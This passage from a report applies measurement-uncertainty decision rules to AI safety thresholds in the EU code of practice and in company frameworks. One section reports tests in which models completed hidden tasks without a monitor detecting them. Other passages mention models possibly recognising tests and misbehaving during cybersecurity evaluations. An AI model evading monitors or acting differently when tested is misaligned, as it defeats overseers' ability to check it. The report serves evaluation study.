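The risk looks lower when calculated another way. If a model breaches one gate and has a 5% chance of passing that test, its chance of passing all five tests is at most 5%. Both calculations are correct, but they give different probabilities. The earlier calculation follows the Bayesian approach of JCGM 106 and gives the probability that a model is acceptable, given its results. This one gives the probability that the procedure would pass an unacceptable model, which is the frequentist approach of ISO 10576. A rule for several gates should state which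 probability it limits.

Under either approach, the chance of a false fail grows with the number of tests. If an acceptable model has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all. A developer whose model fails one test may be tempted to retest only that one, which is another form of testing until the model passes.

### One model or many

The conformance probability describes the risk for one item, which metrologists call *specific risk*. *Global risk* is the average over many items from the same source. OIML's guide explains the difference with a machine that makes 1,500-ohm resistors, which must be accurate to within 0.2 ohms. The manufacturer measures each one with a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms and accepts it if the reading is within 0.18 ohms of 1,500. The table shows what happens to 100 typical resistors.

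| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the specification | 83 | 7 |
| Breaches the specification | 1 | 9 |

About 1% of the accepted resistors are faulty, compared with 10% of those the machine makes. That 1% is an average, and the risk is higher for resistors measured near the limit. A resistor measured exactly at the acceptance limit has a 31% chance of breaching the specification, judging by its reading alone. ILAC warns that an instrument may pass under a rule that keeps the average risk at 2% and still have a specific risk close to 50%.

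Average risk suits a manufacturer that sells thousands of resistors and can replace the bad ones. A developer releases only a few leading models, and millions of people may use each one. If one of them were a false pass, a low average risk over many models would do little to protect its users. A regulator that oversees hundreds of models could reasonably limit the average risk as well, but it would need to know how true failure rates vary across those models.

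### What earlier results change

The formula for conformance probability assumes weak prior information, but a tester sometimes knows a good deal beforehand. If the earlier knowledge also follows a bell curve, with estimate y₀ and standard uncertainty u₀, the combined estimate is a weighted average:

y(combined) = ( y₀/u₀² + y/u² ) / ( 1/u₀² + 1/u² )

The combined variance is 1 / (1/u₀² + 1/u²), which is smaller than either variance alone. For the resistor at the acceptance limit, knowing the machine's usual output reduces the chance of a breach from 31% to 16%.

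Suppose that, in the invented test, extensive testing of the developer's earlier models had shown true rates around 3%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Combining this with the measured 2.98% gives a conformance probability of about 99%. If those rates had centred on 6% instead, the same measurement would give a combined estimate of 5.3% and a conformance probability of about 36%. The prior from the earlier models would determine the verdict in both cases, because it is more precise than the test.

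A manufacturer can rely on a prior because the same machine keeps making the same kind of resistor. A new AI model may differ from its predecessors in ways that affect safety, so earlier results should get less weight, through a larger prior uncertainty u₀. A developer who wants to pass also has a reason to base the prior on predecessors with favourable results. The simplest safeguard is a rule that either excludes prior information or fixes the prior before the test.

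### Gates described in words

The formulas require a numerical limit, and some capability gates have none. UKAS discusses similar tests in other fields, such as an inspector classifying the fading of a textile as none, mild, moderate, strong or total. UKAS considers it meaningless to calculate a measurement uncertainty for "moderate", but a laboratory can check how often the inspector misclassifies reference samples and publish that error rate. AI evaluators could do the same with reference cases whose answers other experts have already agreed on.

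UKAS also calculates the risk for scales with distinct levels. If an examiner's verdict is equally likely to be one level too low, correct or one level too high, an item placed at the last acceptable level has a one-in-three chance of belonging at the next, unacceptable one. If evaluators who judged a model to be at OpenAI's "High" level were this unreliable, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was really at "Critical".

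### Whether guard bands stop everything

Critics can fairly object that guard bands block too many good models. In the invented test, a model with a true rate of 2%, well inside the gate, would fail the 95% rule about half the time. ILAC's table of common rules includes a stricter one, with a guard band of three standard uncertainties, which would put the acceptance limit at −0.6%. Under that rule, even a perfectly safe model would usually fail, because the autograder would wrongly mark about four of its 400 responses as harmful, and the model could pass with at most two marked.

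Most of this problem comes from the test's imprecision. With a standard uncertainty of 0.5 points, the same 95% rule would set the acceptance limit at 4.2%. A guard band therefore gives the developer a reason to make the test more precise, which simple acceptance does not do without a cap on uncertainty.

The required probability is also a choice. The invented model would pass under an 80% rule, which has an acceptance limit of 3.44%, but fail under a 90% rule, which has a limit of 2.62%. If a false pass is C times as bad as a false fail, the expected loss is lowest when the model passes only if its conformance probability is above C/(C + 1). A 95% rule therefore implies that a false pass is 19 times as bad as a false fail, and an 80% rule implies that it is four times as bad. With a conformance probability of 86%, the invented model should pass only if a false pass is less than about six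 times as bad. This calculation counts every breach as equally serious, although a true rate of 5.1% is less worrying than one of 15%.

### Whether guard bands reward gaming

If the guard band depends on the developer's own uncertainty estimate, the developer can make passing easier by leaving out sources of uncertainty. Suppose the developer corrected the autograder's errors but counted only simple sampling error, ignoring topics and the other three sources. The standard uncertainty would be about 1.1 points and the acceptance limit would be 3.2%, so the model would pass, although it would fail on the same responses under the full uncertainty budget.

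Regulators in other fields have dealt with this by using a fixed guard band. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency calculates the band from a maximum permitted uncertainty, so every laboratory applies the same limit regardless of its own uncertainty. The agency usually bases that maximum on the laboratories' results in joint quality checks. An AI regulator could set a maximum standard uncertainty of 1.2 points for the 5% gate, which would give every developer an acceptance limit of about 3.0%. The invented model's 2.98% would just meet this limit, but its uncertainty of 1.86 points would exceed the maximum. The developer would have to improve the test before the result could count.

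With a fixed guard band, a developer gains nothing by claiming an uncertainty far below the maximum allowed, but also has no incentive to improve a test that already qualifies. A developer whose uncertainty is just over the maximum would still gain from understating it, so someone independent has to check the uncertainty budget.

### Uncertainty in the gate itself

It can make sense to calculate a conformance probability even when the limit is a rough judgement. The people who chose the 5% gate, for example, may have had no strong reason to prefer it to 4% or 6%. In its guide, OIML accepts that the consequences of a wrong decision may be hard to assess when setting a limit, for example in food safety, but it treats this as a separate problem from measurement uncertainty and takes the limit as a fixed constant.

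One reason to keep the threshold separate from the allowance for measurement error is to avoid counting the same error twice. Suppose a regulator considers a rate of 8% tolerable but sets the threshold at 5% to allow for errors in testing. If the developer then applies a guard band for the same errors, the acceptance limit drops to 1.94%. ISO recommends that limits make no allowance for measurement uncertainty, explicit or implicit.

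ILAC notes that some test standards already allow for typical uncertainty in their limits and therefore use simple acceptance. UKAS requires an explanation of how a standard has taken uncertainty into account, not just an assertion that it has. Likewise, the people who set a safety margin in an AI gate, including the one in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, should state whether it covers errors in the test, doubts about how much harm is tolerable, or both.

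Adding doubt about the gate to the uncertainty budget would hide a disagreement about where to set it. In the invented test, the conformance probability is 71% for a gate of 4% and 95% for a gate of 6%, but giving the gate a standard uncertainty of 1 point would lower the probability only from 86% to 83%. More test requests can't show which gate is right, because that depends on how much harm people are willing to tolerate. If new evidence about harm justifies a different gate, the people responsible should change it before the next test, so that they can't choose one that the model happens to meet.

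## How developers and regulators handle uncertainty at their thresholds

Decision rules in metrology need a defined quantity, a numerical limit and an agreement about who bears the risk of error. The rules for advanced AI models rarely have all three. The EU's threshold for training compute has a defined quantity and a numerical limit, but no rule for estimates close to that limit. Most capability thresholds at AI companies have no single number to compare with a score, so experts have to judge whether a model has crossed them.

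### The safety margin in the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, describes how to fulfil those duties. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that providers who follow the code comply with the Act.

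Measure 4.1 of the code requires providers to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached. When providers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty. The table applies these kinds of uncertainty to the invented test, where the model's estimated harmful-compliance rate is 2.98% and the threshold is 5%.

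| Uncertainty about | Example in the code | Equivalent in the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | Capabilities improve after the assessment | New tools or further training raise the rate after release |
| The assessment | Weak elicitation, or a poor record of similar assessments | The 1.86 points in the budget, and the errors left out of it |
| Safeguards | People circumvent or disable them | Attackers find a way round the production filters |

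A guard band calculated from an uncertainty budget covers only part of the second row. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and to take these uncertainties into account, but it gives no formula for the whole margin, no minimum probability and no unit. The hypothetical developer could fail the model by reserving 3.06 points for a 95% rule, or pass it by describing the 2.02 points between its estimate and the gate as the margin.

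Measure 7.2 makes the second approach harder to defend. The provider must give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including details of the margins. It must also list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. However, neither measure expressly requires the provider to fix the size of the margin before seeing the results.

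Under Measure 4.2, a provider may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so the burden of proof is on the provider. If they are not, the provider must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The code does not limit the number of reassessments, so a provider could keep testing until the model passes.

Providers also choose the level of risk they consider acceptable. CSET argues that defining it in advance prevents them from adjusting it when they want to release a model. This protection is incomplete, because providers may revise their frameworks. They must explain each revision in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days, so the regulator could see whether the acceptable level of risk had changed.

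### Test quality and comparisons with an older model

Appendix 3 of the code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary lists ways to demonstrate internal validity, including large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, and repeated runs under different conditions. These are optional examples, so a provider could argue that it had met the requirement without reporting any uncertainty intervals.

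The requirements for elicitation are firmer. Providers must elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, using tools and scaffolding at least as good as those they expect users to have. A provider that looks for a qualified external evaluator and finds none must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

Appendix 2 comes closest to a statistical decision rule. It reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant capability benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The provider must also allow for measurement errors with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

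These two phrases can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on a benchmark of 200 questions and the new model scores 63%. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points. A provider could argue that the 3-point increase is within the margin of error, and a smaller benchmark would make that argument easier. Under a guarded rule with 95% confidence, the new model would have to score about 8 points below the reference before the provider could show that it was no more capable. The requirement for a safety margin favours the guarded reading, but the code does not give the size of either margin.

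### The 30% allowance for training compute

Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) lets providers estimate this figure by any method, as long as they believe, in their best judgement, that the estimate is accurate to within 30%. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties.

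One method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed that they achieved. For example, the guidelines estimate the compute for a language model that took 370,000 hours of chip time. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the true utilisation were 40%, the result would be 20% lower, so this one assumption could use up two thirds of the allowance.

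The guidelines' annex on compute specifies how accurate an estimate must be, but not what to do when the 30% range includes the threshold. If a provider reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 11.7 × 10²⁴. If every value in that range is equally likely, there is a 31% chance that the model exceeds the threshold. To rule this out, the provider would need an estimate of at most 7.7 × 10²⁴. Taking the reported figure at face value, and so treating the model as below the threshold, amounts to simple acceptance.

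The definition of training compute can matter more than the error in measuring it. Providers must count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including data they later discard, but they need not count the computation used to train a larger "parent" model that they distil into a smaller one. A distilled model may therefore stay below the threshold even if its parent required far more computation.

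The choice of threshold can also have a larger effect than a 30% error. The Commission's working paper proposed a separate threshold of 10²² FLOP for classifying models as general-purpose, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. CSET gives the threshold in force as 10²³ FLOP, ten times higher.

A regulator also has to verify what providers declare. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how difficult it is to estimate compute for complex architectures and to detect undeclared training runs. An undeclared run could cause an error much larger than 30%.

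### Early buffers and precautionary classification

The first company frameworks tried to build in a fixed margin. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase. Because the buffer was larger than the interval between tests, a model should have triggered a warning before it became dangerous. The margin was mainly meant to cover growth in capability between tests and was not based on an estimate of the tests' own errors.

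Google DeepMind similarly set "alert thresholds" below the capability levels that concerned it. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level, but the company judged that the model had not reached the level itself.

A more recent approach is *precautionary classification*, in which a developer gives a model the stricter treatment because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent two months later. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes a threshold called CB-1, and that it conservatively treats its recent models as if they do. A model passes CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

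This is guarded acceptance without a stated probability. The developer exempts the model from the stricter treatment only if the evidence that it is below the threshold is strong enough, but does not specify how strong. One company might apply the stricter treatment when the chance of a dangerous capability is above 1%, and another when it is above 20%. Under the earlier formula for weighing the two kinds of error, the first company would be treating a missed danger as 99 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards, and the second as four times as bad.

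This caution also has drawbacks for users. Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, because the model was more capable than its predecessors. The company acknowledged that the filters would block some harmless requests.

Precautionary classification also shifts uncertainty from the model to its safeguards. Once the safeguards are in place, Anthropic may spend less effort determining whether the model has crossed the threshold. The public's safety then depends on how well the safeguards work, and the pass/fail tests of those safeguards have their own measurement errors. Anthropic describes the remaining catastrophic risk in this category as low but not negligible.

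### Near the threshold for novel weapons

A model crosses Anthropic's next threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It restricted access to some biology capabilities anyway. The outcome resembles a pass conditional on extra safeguards.

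Claude Opus 5 came close to the same threshold in July 2026. It performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic nevertheless judged it the weaker model and did not give it the expanded safeguards. The company's reasons were that Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks.

The main example was an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design campaign and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs, at different effort settings, and delivered 17 designs in one and none in the other. If the two models were equally able and only one of the three runs delivered all 30 designs, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done these experiments at scale. Such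 experiments may reveal weaknesses that short tests miss, but three runs are weak statistical evidence for a difference between models.

Comparisons like this one also carry over any mistake about the reference model. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its AI research threshold because the model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. That argument is sound if Mythos 5 is below the threshold, but otherwise Sonnet 5 could be less capable and still cross it.

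Anthropic relied heavily on human experts to decide whether Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, had reached the CB-2 threshold. The experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0, no better than a textbook, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The median rating from the biology experts was 2. Anthropic concluded that the model's weak ideas, poor strategic judgement and hard-to-spot mistakes kept it below the threshold. Nobody gave the highest rating, which supports that conclusion, but the wide disagreement among the three chemists suggests that another panel could have given quite different ratings.

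### When a score crosses a line

Some of Anthropic's biology tests have numerical benchmarks, including two long virology tasks on which the company considers a score above 0.80 notable. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872, and the text gives no interval for either score. A small change in the test could have brought the first score below the benchmark. This uncertainty did not affect the decision, because Anthropic already treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities.

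A change to another virology test shows how large such effects can be. When Anthropic updated the test to suit newer models, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Both remained far above the experts' average of 0.221, so the change would matter only for a threshold set between the models' scores.

Anthropic's framework has a Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships and change people's beliefs over time without their noticing. In a simulated social network, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual training to refuse harmful requests had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, with eight attempts at each. These scores were within the range that Anthropic associates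 with Tier 2, but the company classified the result as "inconclusive."

Anthropic gave two reasons. The first was that the scores were close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. This is not evidence that the model is below the threshold, since a model may be more capable than the test can measure. The second was that Claude simulated the targets, and real people may react differently. This population mismatch could make the scores too high or too low.

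This treatment reverses the burden of proof that Anthropic applies to CB-1, where a model gets the stricter classification unless the company can rule out the capability. For manipulation, Anthropic withholds the stricter classification until the evidence is conclusive, which is guarded rejection. The difference may be justified, for example because the fully trained model refused these tasks and Anthropic was still strengthening its safeguards. But a decision rule written beforehand would have specified how to classify a model when the result is inconclusive.

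### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 did not cross this threshold. The most important evidence was that its staff had used the model extensively and the model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers. The company also found no sustained doubling in its internal measures of progress. For competitive reasons, it publishes these measures only in part. It gave no estimate or interval for the acceleration, although the threshold sets a numerical limit on it.

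Anthropic reported an interval for a general capability index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Opus 5 scored 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5, which scored 161.3. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for this index, which the company uses to see whether progress is speeding up.

The interval may also be too narrow. Anthropic calculated it by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, the standard deviation across such overlapping subsets is only about half the usual standard error. Unless Anthropic corrected for this, the interval understates how much the index would change with different benchmarks.

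Anthropic once relied more on numerical tests. It had a set of research tasks that any model capable of speeding up AI research should be able to do, so a model that failed them was clearly below the threshold. Opus 5 exceeded the highest human performance levels on all but two of the tasks. On one, it made a program run 449 times faster, when a 300-fold speed-up was equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Passing the tasks did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, but the tests could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic stopped relying on them.

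A newer internal test, CoBench, measures whether a model can find the causes of real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff have solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and it counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that the model cannot. Staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work, yet it scored slightly lower, possibly because it investigated problems more briefly. Anthropic doubts that the shorter investigations affected the score much, but in a test meant to rule out a capability, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

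METR tested Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and reviewed other information from Anthropic. It concluded that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" research projects lasting several weeks. This finding supports Anthropic's decision, though METR did not set out to verify compliance with the company's threshold.

METR also noted that acceleration is hard to measure. In a survey about an earlier model, Anthropic's staff reported an average productivity gain of about fourfold, while the company estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR suspects that the staff's figures were too high. Because the threshold is a factor of two, the result depends on how Anthropic converts individual productivity into overall progress. Anthropic acknowledges that its indicators lag behind events and that it is less confident in this assessment than before.

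### From "very low" to "low" risk

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. In July 2026 it rated this risk as very low for Opus 5. In an August report on its models, it raised the rating to low because it had become more uncertain after disclosures of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. It kept the low rating for Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

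Raising a rating because of uncertainty makes sense, since a rating based on the upper end of an interval should rise when the interval widens, even if the best estimate stays the same. But Anthropic's explanation gives no probabilities for "low" and "very low", so a reader cannot calculate how much the uncertainty grew. In June, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the summary of its report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which described the risk as low although the detailed section described it as very low. A reader could find that mistake only by comparing the two passages.

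Anthropic's results on one part of this risk also need intervals. Anthropic tested whether models could complete hidden tasks without a monitoring system detecting them. Against a newer monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with its reasoning turned off and 13.9% with it on. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings against an older monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining the oversight in place. Distinguishing 22% from 15% with 95% confidence would take about 235 independent attempts per model. Without the number of attempts or an interval, the figures do not show whether the difference is real.

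### How the companies' rules compare

OpenAI also defines its thresholds mostly in words. Its early precautions for Astra were closer to Anthropic's approach for CB-1 than for manipulation. xAI's 2025 limit on restricted queries was easier to check.

| Threshold | Quantity and limit | Treatment of doubtful cases | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known weapons (CB-1) | Described in words | Treated as crossed | Developer and users |
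| Anthropic: manipulation (Tier 2) | In words, with a 10% limit on human oversight | Not treated as crossed until the evidence is conclusive | Mostly the public |
| Anthropic: AI research | In words, with a doubling of progress as a guide | Expert judgement | Not specified |
| OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | Described in words | Expert judgement, with early precautions for Astra | Mostly the developer, for Astra |
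| Google DeepMind: cybersecurity alert (2025) | A warning level below the main threshold | Further assessment | Developer |
| xAI: restricted queries (2025) | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | No published rule | Mostly the public |

### Binding numbers or expert judgement

Supporters of numerical rules want limits that bind developers and that outsiders can check. Anyone who knows the chips used, the training hours and the utilisation can recalculate an estimate of training compute, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether a model seemed close to replacing its researchers. Commercial pressure makes binding, checkable limits more important. CSET reported in 2025 that acceptable risk levels seemed to be "almost universally undefined" at AI companies, so each company could decide how much risk to impose on the public when it wanted to release a model.

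Supporters of expert judgement reply that a precise number can still measure the wrong thing. The independent experts who led drafting of the EU code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models may exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, although the rules are meant only for the most advanced. The largest errors, such as those from weak elicitation or a model recognising the test, are also often impossible to quantify. Experts can combine scores with daily experience, interviews and observations of how a model fails.

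Anthropic's research tasks support this view up to a point. If the human performance levels had been a binding limit, Opus 5 would have exceeded it on most tasks, although Anthropic's staff did not consider the model close to replacing researchers. But the tasks were meant only to rule the capability out. A numerical limit can work well for that purpose if it includes a margin for errors that make scores too low. When a model exceeds the limit, experts have to decide whether it has the capability, and the rule should specify who bears the burden of proof.

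Expert judgement can have a decision rule too. Before a release decision, each expert could record a probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and the developer could compare the average with a limit set in advance. Measure 4.1 of the EU code already mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, and these records would make it possible to check that accuracy. The check would be slow. If experts made 20 independent decisions, each with an accurately stated 10% chance of error, about two should be wrong, but there would be a 12% chance of seeing no errors. Some errors might also never be discovered.

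Researchers have proposed combining the two approaches more formally by using *Bayesian networks* to set thresholds for cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain factors in which each link has a probability that one factor affects another. Experts estimate the probabilities, and test results update them. The threshold then applies to the probability of harm instead of a test score.

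In an invented example, experts think there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out a certain kind of attack. A test detects this ability 90% of the time when it is present, but also gives a positive result 30% of the time when it is absent. After a positive result, the probability that the model has the ability is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

The experts also estimate that the chance of a serious attack within a year is 10% if the model has the ability and 1% if it doesn't. After a positive test result, the overall chance is 0.43 × 10% + 0.57 × 1%, or about 4.9%. After a negative result, it is about 1.3%. If the limit were 3%, the model would fail after a positive result and pass after a negative one.

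The answer still depends on judgement, and changing a single figure that nobody has measured can change the outcome. If the experts had estimated a 5% chance of attack instead of 10% for a model with the ability, the overall chance after a positive result would be 2.7%, and the model would pass. Publishing the network would at least let a regulator see that figure, ask for the evidence behind it and recalculate the result with a different one.

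## Reporting the result so that others can check it

A regulator can question a figure only if the developer publishes it. If a developer publishes only a score and a verdict, readers must take its definitions, uncertainty budget and decision rule on trust.

### What a complete statement contains

The table lists the parts of a complete statement and what a reader can do with each one.

| Part of the statement | What a reader can do with it |
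|---|---|
| Measurand | See whether the test matches the use in question, such as one attempt or ten |
| Gate | Compare the result with the limit |
| Model version and settings | Tell whether the result applies to the product on sale |
| Estimate, with the raw count | Repeat any correction |
| Interval, with its coverage and method | Tell a 95% interval from a standard error |
| Uncertainty budget | Recalculate the total with a different value for a doubtful source |
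| One-sided errors without a figure | See in which direction the result may be wrong |
| Decision rule, and when the developer fixed it | Check that the rule is older than the result |
| Verdict, with its probability of error | Apply a stricter or looser rule |
| Conditions that would void the result | Know when to ask for a new test |

A developer can choose the decision rule after the test and still report that it was "fixed before testing", so readers need outside evidence of the rule's date. The developer can provide that evidence by publishing the rule or sending it to a regulator before testing begins. The developer should also report how many times it tested the same model, because repeated testing makes a false pass more likely.

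### The invented result, written twice

Suppose the hypothetical developer had chosen the 95% rule before testing. A bare statement of the result would be:

> Harmful-compliance rate 3.5%, pass.

A full statement takes about 120 words:

> We measured the harmful-compliance rate of release candidate 2 on single plain requests from the public, with production settings and filters on. The gate is a rate of at most 5%, and we decided before testing that the model would pass if the probability of meeting the gate was at least 95%. The autograder marked 14 of 400 responses (40 topics) as harmful. After correction for the autograder's errors (sensitivity 85%, specificity 99%), the rate is 2.98%, with a standard uncertainty of 1.86 percentage points (sampling 1.51, topic mix 0.87, autograder 0.53, settings 0.40) and a 95% interval of 0.5% to 7.6% (gamma distribution). The probability of meeting the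 gate is 87%, so the model fails. The uncertainty does not cover attackers who target weak topics, untested languages, or the possibility that the model recognized it was being tested, which would make the true rate higher. This was the only test of this version, and the result is void if the model, filters or settings change.

(The 87% comes from the same skewed curve as the interval. The simpler normal formula gave 86%.)

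The verdicts differ because the bare statement compares the raw rate with the threshold and ignores the decision rule. The full statement also shows that the model probably meets the threshold but failed because there was too little evidence.

Readers of the full statement can repeat most of the arithmetic. They can use the two error rates to correct 3.5% to 2.98%, and combine the four components to get 1.86 points. With 400 unrelated requests, the sampling figure would be about 1.10 points after the correction, so readers can tell from the stated 1.51 that the developer allowed for requests on the same topic getting similar responses.

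Readers can also change the inputs. Someone who thinks the developer's staff underestimated the effect of the topic mix can double that component, which lowers the probability of meeting the gate to about 80% but doesn't change the verdict. A reader who considers an 80% rule sufficient can see that the model would pass it on the developer's own figures, though only narrowly if those figures understate the topic component.

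Readers cannot check the 14 marks from the statement alone. They would need the responses, or at least a table of results by topic. The uncertainty certificate that Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov proposed could carry the statement's information in a form that software can read.

### The STREAM standard

The most detailed published template for such statements, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers chemical and biological risks. It sets out 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish with new models, and draws on comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so no single test has to meet all 28.

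The standard assesses only reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can score full marks if it describes the test completely. The model report itself must contain all the information, even if an earlier paper on the benchmark does too. The first version of the standard covers benchmarks but not red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task.

Three of the criteria apply directly to pass/fail decisions. To meet the minimum for criterion 1.ii, a developer must state whether a score could be strong evidence to "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. For full credit, the developer must also give the score ranges, justify them and state whether it set them before or after the test. In the standard's example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory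 problems. Novices score 60%, and the test is probably easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and would lead to further testing.

The criterion does not require evaluators to state how they treat uncertainty near such a limit. On a test of 100 independent questions, a score of 57% has a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 67%, so it is weak evidence that the model's true score is below 60%. A rule requiring 95% confidence that the true score is below 60% would allow a measured score of at most about 52%.

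A limit based on human performance is also uncertain. STREAM's sample answer for a human baseline describes 15 experts who scored 62% on average, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. If a gate is defined as "below expert level", the comparison should include the uncertainty in the expert score, because that score is a measurement. The invented 5% gate, by contrast, is a choice about how much harm to tolerate.

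Criterion 4.ii requires the developer to report a suitable measure of uncertainty, such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level. For full credit, the developer must also state the number of runs and give the figures in text, in a table or on a clearly labelled graph.

A report can meet this criterion and still leave out most of the uncertainty. In one of STREAM's examples, a fictional model has an average score of 47.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5% based on ten runs. Dividing 8.2 by √10 and multiplying by 1.96 gives 5.1 points, almost half the width of that interval, so the interval seems to reflect only the variation between runs. Another example describes a test with 48 questions. On a test of that size, accounting for the choice of questions could widen the interval to as much as 14 points either side, which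 would put its upper end above 60%. The criterion would be stronger if it required developers to name the sources of variation that an interval includes.

Under criterion 6.ii, a developer reports its *falsification conditions*, meaning results that would have led it to a different conclusion, and whether it registered them in advance. In the invented test, the developer could have written beforehand that the model would fail if 11 or more of the 400 responses were marked. Other criteria in the same group cover how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they had any notable disagreements about them.

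### Three company reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report independently and wrote down their reasons, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three then settled disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

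Sixteen of the 23 criteria in the summary were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. The reports met a smaller share of the criteria for individual tests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. No test in the Opus 4 report exceeded 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report exceeded 5 of 19.

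All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models look for problems in laboratory work. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it, although its report met the fewest criteria overall, so the number of criteria a report meets is a poor guide to how well it covers uncertainty. Unlike the other two companies, Google DeepMind left out the human scores on this test. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the Gemini results, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken a harder version than the model.

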